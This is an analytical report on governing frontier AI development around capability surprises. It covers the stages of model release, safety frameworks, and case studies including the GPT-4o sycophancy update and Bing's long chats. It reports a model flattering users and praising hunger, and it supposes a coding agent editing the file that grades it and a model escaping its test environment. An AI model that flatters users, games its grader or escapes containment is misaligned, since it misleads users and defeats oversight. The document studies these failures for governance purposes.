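# Governing AI labs on the assumption that the next model will surprise its developers

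## How a frontier model is built, tested and released

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and Meta, xAI and China's DeepSeek compete with them. Their models are general-purpose, so the same one can debug a program, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. Because the frontier moves quickly, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international experts, defines frontier AI by capability rather than by a fixed size or amount of computing power. It adds that such systems may create major risks that are hard to anticipate fully.

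A model reaches the public through a series of decisions, and the people making them usually know more at each one than they did at the last. The example here is an imaginary successor to a product that a developer already sells.

### Training

Before training a model, the developer chooses its size, its training data and how much computing power to use, and then commits a great many specialised chips to the job. The only evidence at this point is the previous model's results and some experiments on much smaller models. From these, engineers can estimate fairly well how accurately the new model will predict text, but their estimates of what it will be able to do are much rougher.

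Pretraining comes next. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called the model weights. A training program feeds the network text, compares its prediction of each next fragment with the fragment that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer, so companies guard the file against theft. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model.

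A newly pretrained model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. To make it more useful, the developer trains it with reinforcement learning. The developer sets the model tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming jobs with automatic checks, then scores its attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks now train the model to work as an agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with little human help. An agent told to fix a fault in a program will read the files, change the code, run the checks and try again if they fail.

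During training, the developer can test intermediate copies of the model and decide whether to continue, change course or stop. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of frontier developers, cautions that a benchmark (a standardised test) may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, the further training that prepares it for use. A low score halfway through training is therefore only weak evidence that the finished model will score low.

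### Testing

When training is complete or nearly complete, the developer runs its main evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do in particular fields. Alongside these tests, red teamers look for weaknesses in the model and ways to misuse it. The most important safety question is whether the model could help someone cause harm on a very large scale, for example with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to approach this question.

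The easiest way to assess a new model is to compare it with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the company infers that it is safe too. This works for models behind the frontier, but it can't show much about a model that outperforms all earlier ones, which is the case that matters here.

In a second method, experts identify a skill, such as competence in a wet laboratory, whose absence stops most would-be attackers. Testers then check whether the model can supply that skill to a novice. The most direct method simulates a large part of the threat. Novices work through a harmless stand-in for the real steps, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates. Studies with human participants take longer than automated benchmarks, but they give better evidence about the real world.

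The Frontier Model Forum lists "expected model capabilities" among the considerations that shape a developer's choice of testing method. This is a sensible way to use limited time. But a developer that expects little from a model has a reason to test it lightly, and a light test is less likely to show that the expectation was wrong.

The other difficulty is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. The same model can fail a task with one prompt and pass it with another, or pass only when given a search engine and an hour to work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes more generally that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, prompting, attached tools and the other systems it works with. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not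 do the task under those conditions. It might still succeed under better ones, and outsiders with more time than the testers had may be the first to find out.

Developers commonly summarise their findings in a system card, a document that describes a model's intended uses, test results, limits and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that adoption of such documents is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically examine how people might misuse their systems.

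### Use inside the company, then outside it

Internal use means any running of a model inside the company, including tests, research and everyday work, before or without public release. The most important decision is whether to let staff and the company's automated systems rely on the model for real work. At that point the developer has early test results but hardly any experience of the model in ordinary conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes the company's review before internal deployment. Such a review is useful because a model can do damage from inside the company even if no customer ever uses it.

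Many developers then open the model to a limited group of outside testers, selected customers and sometimes government agencies. The developer decides whom to trust and on what terms. By this point it has its full test results and some weeks of internal experience, and it is about to learn what people outside the company do with the model.

Anthropic's Mythos shows how important this stage can be. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular grading of AI companies, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. The institute places it among the systems whose abilities the companies judged too consequential to release without robust restriction. Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards,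 was released to the public in June 2026. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, which shows that decisions about a model can continue after general release and that the developer does not make all of them.

Safeguards of this sort often include a misuse classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks those that look like help with, for example, a biological weapon. The ability remains in the model's weights, so the classifier's value depends on how hard it is to get round. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find "jailbreaks" that defeat its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that the company built for the same job and compared with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. Anthropic's goal was for the system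 to match or beat the combined findings of hundreds of bounty participants, and it marked the goal complete in October.

At general release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model. By then the developer has learned all it will learn before release, but it still does not know how a very large number of strangers will use the model with their own tools and for their own purposes. The developer can also decide not to release the model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company suspended general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

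The release decision matters more for an open-weight model because it is close to final. People who have downloaded the file can run it without any classifier, and the developer cannot recall the copies. When a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer continues to retrain it, adjust its safeguards or connect it to new tools. Any of these changes can alter what users are able to do with it, so someone has to decide when an updated model is different enough to need fresh scrutiny.

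### Safety frameworks

Developers have tried to make many of these decisions in advance by writing safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are named levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

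The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025 and found that they differed in what they covered. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven addressed full elicitation, without which a test can easily miss the ability that the threshold describes.

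The number of developers with a framework was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu collected every public version for *Silent Revision* (2026). The table gives the latest version he found for each company.

| Developer | Framework | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 1.0, February 2025 |
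| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 1.0, July 2024 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2.0, July 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 |
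| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | June 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute found no public framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, three of China's leading developers, or at France's Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments. Existing frameworks also change often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026.

These documents began as voluntary promises, but the law now requires some of them from the largest developers. California's Senate Bill 53, most of which took effect in January 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to publish a framework and comply with it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), these are developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue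 in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

California's statute also covers models before their release. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains that a developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use and the security of unreleased weights. The framework must also state when a change to a model is large enough to require a new public report. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must likewise keep a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

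California's legislators left the content of the frameworks largely to the companies. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain this as a response to a dilemma about evidence. Legislators who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting too long for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the means to check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

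### Why each decision rests partly on a guess

Developers can't specify what a model will be able to do the way a car maker specifies a top speed. Engineers choose the data, the tasks and the scoring, but nobody writes the part of the model that finds flaws in software, for example. That ability may or may not develop as the training program adjusts the weights to reduce errors and raise scores. Engineers can aim at an ability, such as by training heavily on programming, but they can't tell from the plan how strong it will become or what other abilities will develop with it. Nor can they yet get a reliable list of abilities by inspecting the finished weights, so they have to run the model to find out what it can do.

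Testing a model after it is trained helps a good deal, but it covers only the tasks and conditions that the testers thought to try. The results also go out of date when the next, larger model arrives. In its August report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its own risk assessment the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If they did, a careful study of the current model would be a poor guide to the next one.

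Waiting for better evidence is only a partial solution, because the most informative evidence tends to arrive when decisions have become harder to reverse. Before training, the developer can drop the project without harming anyone outside the company, but it knows least about what it would be building. After general release, it quickly learns what the model can do from people who are already using those capabilities.

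The developer has to act on a forecast at every step, and anyone writing a framework in advance has to predict which abilities will matter and roughly when they will appear. Most sensible promises will work if the forecast is right, but it is less clear which ones will still protect people if it is wrong.

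## What counts as a capability surprise

A capability surprise occurs when a developer makes a decision that depends on a model being unlikely to do something, and someone later discovers that the model can do it or does it. Suppose a company releases a model to all its customers without a misuse classifier for chemistry, because its own chemists think the model is too weak to help anyone make a nerve agent. If an outside researcher shows a month later that the model can help, the company has had a capability surprise. If the company had installed the classifier anyway, the chemists would still have been wrong, but this would not count as a capability surprise because no decision would have depended on their judgment.

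The definition depends on what the developer believed at a particular moment as much as on the model, so the same ability can surprise one company and not another. It can also surprise a company that never thought about it, since leaving a possibility out of a plan has the same effect as judging it impossible. A useful check is whether the developer would have decided differently had it known about the ability. The definition excludes abilities that a developer expected but that failed to appear, because their absence may be expensive but doesn't defeat a safety measure.

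American defence planners used the term "capability surprise" well before AI companies had this problem. The Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise*, the report of a 2008 study for the US Department of Defense, separated "known surprises", the few that the country ought to anticipate, from "surprising surprises", which seem to emerge without warning from many other possibilities. The board assumed that nobody can eliminate surprise. AI developers face an odd version of this problem because their own products are the source of the surprise.

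### Four ways for a forecast to fail

The most familiar failure is a jump, in which a new model performs well above the trend of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the research group's index of frontier capability rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A developer that extended the earlier trend for two years would have expected a gain of about 16 points and seen about 30.

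An elicitation surprise is the discovery of an ability that the model already had but testers had failed to draw out. *Unexpected capabilities*, a policy explainer from CFG, gives the example that one lie in a hundred tests proves a model can lie, while a hundred honest answers don't rule it out.

A model's abilities and biases can go unnoticed because nobody has thought to test for them. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) deliberately tested general-purpose language models on a use they opposed. They gave the models short descriptions of real defendants in a Florida county and asked which ones would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm built for this task. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders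 at 2.2 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS.

A combination surprise occurs when a model with tools, or many agents working together, can do what one model alone could not. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that connected several copies of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. Given only a request to synthesise ibuprofen, the system could search the web, work out a procedure and write the code to run a laboratory robot. A language model on its own can't do this, however well someone prompts it.

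There is some evidence that such abilities belong to the combination of a model and its scaffold, the program that organises the model's work. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments that trained models to imitate the full system. Imitators of the same size as the original model performed worse than that system. Larger imitators, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds could narrow or close the gap.

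Elicitation and combination surprises overlap, since good testers also give a model tools. But a developer can reduce elicitation surprises by testing its model more thoroughly, while to avoid combination surprises it also has to guess what other people will attach to the model later.

Finally, a behaviour surprise is an unexpected use of an ability that the developer knew about. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. GPT-3 was already known to be able to discuss many topics, but players found that the right inputs could make the game discuss any topic, which gave them unintended general access to GPT-3. The unexpected use can also come from the model itself. A developer may know that its coding agent can edit files but not expect it to edit the file that grades its work. A capability test could measure the agent's ability to edit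 files accurately and still give no warning that it would use the ability this way.

### Emergence is a different question

Research on "emergence" often comes up in discussions of surprise, but it is about how an ability changes from smaller models to larger ones, not whether the developer expected it. A developer can expect an ability that appears suddenly at a certain size, and can be surprised by a gradual improvement that it wasn't measuring.

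Ganguli and colleagues show that particular abilities can change much less regularly than a model's overall error in predicting text, which researchers call the loss. The loss falls steadily as developers add computing power, data and parameters (weights). But versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered three-digit addition problems correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version managed 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. The researchers compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict on a given day than on average over a season. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly.

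*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One case is Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and suggested building a different type of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. GPT-3's developers had offered a reasonable explanation for the failure, but more scale turned out to be enough.

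The best-known reply came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the scorer gives credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent, the model succeeds with probability p<sup>L</sup>. For a task of ten steps:

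| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 90% to 99% looks like a modest improvement in the left-hand column, and it turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Nothing sudden has happened inside the model. (Errors aren't really independent, as the researchers acknowledge, and an agent that checks its work can recover from some of them. The table is only meant to show the shape of the effect.)

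Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. Accuracy on longer problems showed the familiar jump under all-or-nothing scoring. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote many more test problems and found that the small models got a few right, but too few for a short test to detect. Across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

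This is good evidence that scoring produces many of the jumps, but the disagreement is narrower than "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't ruling out emergent abilities in language models. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks where small models scored near chance, the underlying loss was improving anyway. They objected that this didn't let them predict the scale at which a model would start to succeed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

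Smoothness that is visible only in hindsight doesn't help a developer much with a safety decision. One reason is that usefulness is often all-or-nothing too. A working attack on a computer network may need every step to succeed, so an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten still fails. Another reason is that the developer doesn't know how many steps each dangerous task has, or how accurate the model is at steps that nobody has tested. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a ten-step task 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. To reach 90% on the longer task, it needs 99.9% accuracy per step. So even if the model improves smoothly, it will become useful for different tasks at different times, and the developer would need a separate curve for each task to predict which comes next.

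Later work by Schaeffer with another group makes it look harder for developers to get those curves by choosing smoother metrics. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, one question at a time. On the benchmark they use as their main illustration, the log-probability that a model gave to the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer with the wrong ones on offer, the correlation was that strong for only 40% of questions.

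A model's score is hard to predict because the model can become more confident in the right answer while becoming even more confident in a particular wrong one, and a forecaster has to predict both. Switching to the Brier score, a smoother measure that had made some earlier jumps disappear, did not restore the lost predictability. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact percentages may not carry over to frontier models, but the difficulty of predicting confidence in wrong answers probably does.

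### How much people can add after training

Even a good forecast of a trained model's capabilities can be out of date soon after training, because people keep finding ways to improve what the same weights can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) includes these later modifications in its "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". Davidson and colleagues tried to measure how much such modifications improve capabilities.

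The compute-equivalent gain measures how much an enhancement, such as the ability to use tools, improves a model. It is the ratio C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is the estimated computing power needed to train a model that performs equally well without the enhancement. For instance, a model of under 7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the tools improved performance on those tasks as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The tools gave no gain on translation, even though they included a translator.

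Most of the enhancements reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run, although some techniques made each use of the model much more expensive.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
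|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use a web browser | Over 13× on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26× on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5–50× |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26× on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
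| A program that runs the model as an agent | Over 10× on a programming benchmark | None | About 80× |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that favored their technique. For step-by-step reasoning, they found smaller gains when they used data from newer models. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark, and the measure doesn't work for tasks that no model can do without an enhancement. Readers can't simply multiply the rows together, because enhancements to the same task probably overlap. Taken together, the estimates are still informative and support the researchers' practical conclusion that a test for dangerous abilities gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

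Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applied the same measure to a more important change, the introduction of reasoning models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did as well on a set of PhD-level science questions as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have with about nine times the training compute. Across several pairs of models and benchmarks, Epoch AI's central estimate was a gain equivalent to about ten times the training compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Roughly a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement. The estimate combines the effects of the new training and of letting the model think for longer, and it depends on guesses about which model was built from which.

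*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, isolates the effect of longer runs. The researchers let models work through far more text than published tests usually allow and submit answers repeatedly. This larger budget raised average scores by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It added 0.3 points on a software engineering benchmark whose usual budget was already large, and about as little on a medical one. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems.

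In their tests on 71 hacking exercises, all ten models, including Claude Mythos Preview, were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The tests did not measure the most that any of them could do. Newer models also generally scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A developer that keeps using last year's test budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

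### Hard cases

A capability can count as a surprise even if an outsider predicted it. Suppose a university researcher predicts that a company's next model will be able to break out of its test environment. The company reads the prediction, disagrees, and runs the model with ordinary precautions, and the model breaks out. This is a capability surprise because the company chose those precautions believing that the model couldn't break out. The prediction does affect blame, since the company can no longer say that nobody could have known.

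It is different if the company believed the researcher and went ahead anyway. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Creating Capability Surprise* (2009), a presentation that adapts the Defense Science Board's work, lists among the reasons for being caught by surprise that planners "were willing to take the risk that it wouldn't happen". Whether such a case counts depends on how likely the company thought the ability was. If it put the chance at 2%, the ability is still a surprise, but at 40% it is not much of one, because the company knowingly took a large risk.

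Staff may also disagree about what a model can do, so the sensible test of whether the company was surprised is the assumption behind its decision. If two engineers warned that the model could write working attacks and managers released it without extra safeguards, the company was surprised even though the engineers weren't. It would not have been surprised if the managers had added the safeguards the engineers wanted. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if somebody wrote the assumption down beforehand, because afterwards the company has an interest in saying that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

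An ability can also be a surprise because it arrives earlier than expected. The Lincoln Laboratory list includes this case as "Imagined it, but thought it was years away." Suppose a developer expects models to run complete cyberattacks in 2028 and plans to finish securing its weights by the end of 2027, but the ability arrives in 2026. This is a capability surprise because the developer's plan depended on the date, even though the date was the only thing it got wrong. If the security work had already been complete, the same mistake would have made no difference.

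A developer can forecast well and still be surprised. Suppose its plans rest on twenty independent assumptions, and it correctly estimates that each has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all twenty hold is about 36%, so the developer should expect at least one surprise nearly two times out of three.

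## Abilities and behaviours found after release

The best-documented surprises are those found after a developer gave people outside the company access to a model. Developers find others earlier, during testing and internal use. Five cases from 2020 to 2025 are documented well enough to show roughly what the developer expected, how long the model had been available, who noticed the surprise and what the company did next.

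### GPT-3 turns out to write code

OpenAI built GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text. It described the model in a May 2020 paper and began admitting selected people to a private beta that July. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020), the company wanted outside developers to help explore what the model could do. Within about a week, the web developer Sharif Shameem had adapted GPT-3 to turn requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon" into code for web pages. The game programmer John Carmack called this discovery "almost accidental."

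Jordan Singer, a product designer at the payments company Square, gave GPT-3 several plain-English descriptions of simple phone apps alongside the matching code, and the model could then write such code on its own. The code was sometimes flawed, but a tweak or two usually fixed it. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) reported that the ability "surprised even the designers of GPT-3".

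OpenAI may well have known that GPT-3 could write programs before users posted their demonstrations. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the company found early on that GPT-3 could produce simple programs from short written descriptions, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. Their paper introduces Codex, a model that OpenAI trained further on public code. They collected that code in May 2020, two months before the beta opened, so OpenAI was already interested in programming when the demonstrations appeared.

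The Codex paper also shows how easily a formal test could have missed GPT-3's ability to program. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, GPT-3 scored 0%. That score alone would suggest that GPT-3 couldn't program, yet Singer got usable code out of it by showing it a few examples first. Codex solved 28.8% of the same problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. OpenAI turned the discovery into a product, and a version of Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

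GPT-3's ability to write code is only a borderline case of a capability surprise. OpenAI had opened the beta partly to learn what the model could do, and no known safeguard depended on the model lacking this ability.

### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that a later GPT-3 model was much better at arithmetic than its scores suggested. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they added "Let's think step by step" after each question. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers fed that text back to it with a request for the final answer.

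The middle column in the table below is a control. It gives the score when the researchers left out the reasoning step and changed only the wording that asked for the answer.

| Test | Standard prompt | Standard prompt, answer request reworded | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 17.7% | 22.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4% | 12.5% | 40.7% |
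| Coin Flip (tracking a coin through four possible flips) | 12.8% | 53.8% | 91.4% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step general knowledge) | 12.7% | 54.3% | 54.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 68.8% | 72.6% | 64.6% |

Most of the gain on StrategyQA probably came from getting the model to answer in a form that the scorer would accept. The added sentence seems to have quadrupled the score, but in the control, rewording the answer request raised it almost as much without any reasoning. The arithmetic gains hold up under this control, but the score on CommonsenseQA fell slightly with the added sentence.

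Before this, people usually helped a model by putting solved examples in the prompt, but eight of them raised the MultiArith score only to 33.8%. A group at Google had already shown that examples with written-out reasoning worked much better (93.0% in the new experiments). Kojima and colleagues showed that the model didn't need examples.

The team, from the University of Tokyo and Google, ran the main experiments in April and May 2022, nearly two years after the GPT-3 beta opened, using the same interface as OpenAI's customers. Developers have since built this kind of reasoning into training, as OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes for its reasoning models.

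This is a clear, harmless example of an elicitation surprise. But a developer that had used the 17.7% figure to decide how much protection the model needed would have relied on a number that one sentence in the prompt could more than quadruple.

### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023. Microsoft (2023) later said that it ran on a range of technologies, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The company had designed it mainly for search, and opened a limited preview to selected people in more than 169 countries.

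Some of these people talked to the chatbot for up to two hours. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, wrote that his conversation unsettled him so deeply that he couldn't sleep afterwards (GeekWire). Other users found more ordinary faults, such as wrong financial calculations and trouble with basic questions about the current year (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft responded on 15 February with *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside "our designed tone". Microsoft explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person talking to it. The company also admitted that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

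Two days later, on 17 February, the company limited conversations to five turns (a question and its answer) per session and 50 per day. This was ten days after the unveiling, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT: Microsoft limiting Bing AI chatbot sessions to five queries*. The limit had little effect on most users. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It then raised the limits in steps, to 20 turns per session and 200 per day by 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

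Microsoft misjudged its users as much as its model. If testers mostly ask the short questions that a search engine usually gets, they won't learn how the model behaves after the fifteenth question in a conversation. Satisfaction figures wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In the same first week, 71% of users gave Bing's AI-powered answers a "thumbs up", and problems in a small share of long conversations barely change an average like that.

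### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 and had already changed its personality several times. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing another update, which it didn't announce proactively because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty.

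OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, explains that the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective, and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, gives much more detail about the training and testing. In it, OpenAI also admits that some of its testers had noticed something wrong before the launch.

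The problem began with how OpenAI scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The company combines several reward signals, or scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

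Before launch, the update went through several sorts of testing:

- Automated evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company had research under way on emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy.
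- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage. They seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their main concern was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

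The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on this test even if its answers were bad, and adding more users wouldn't have fixed that. The staff's impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that didn't depend on users liking the answers or on somebody having thought of the problem in advance.

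According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This was quick and removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch could have made the service unstable. The rollback ended about five days after the first users received the update.

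The company then added sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and planned a trial phase for some updates, in which volunteers would give direct feedback. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good.

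The commitment on blocking launches is the most valuable of these changes because letting staff stop a launch over a vague worry could also catch faults that nobody has named yet, whereas a sycophancy test guards against a repeat of the same fault. The commitment will be harder to keep, though, since somebody will have to delay a popular update without being able to say exactly what is wrong with it.

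### Finding where a photograph was taken

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that can work with images, on 16 April 2025. Two days later, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) discussed the risk that a stranger could use someone's Instagram Story to find out where they are.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports tests of an earlier model's ability to identify where photographs were taken. In most cases it could name the city at best, and OpenAI judged that this made it less likely that anyone could find a person's precise location with the model alone. The o3 system card describes tests of whether the new model would refuse to identify people in photographs, but its section on image inputs has no comparable test for places.

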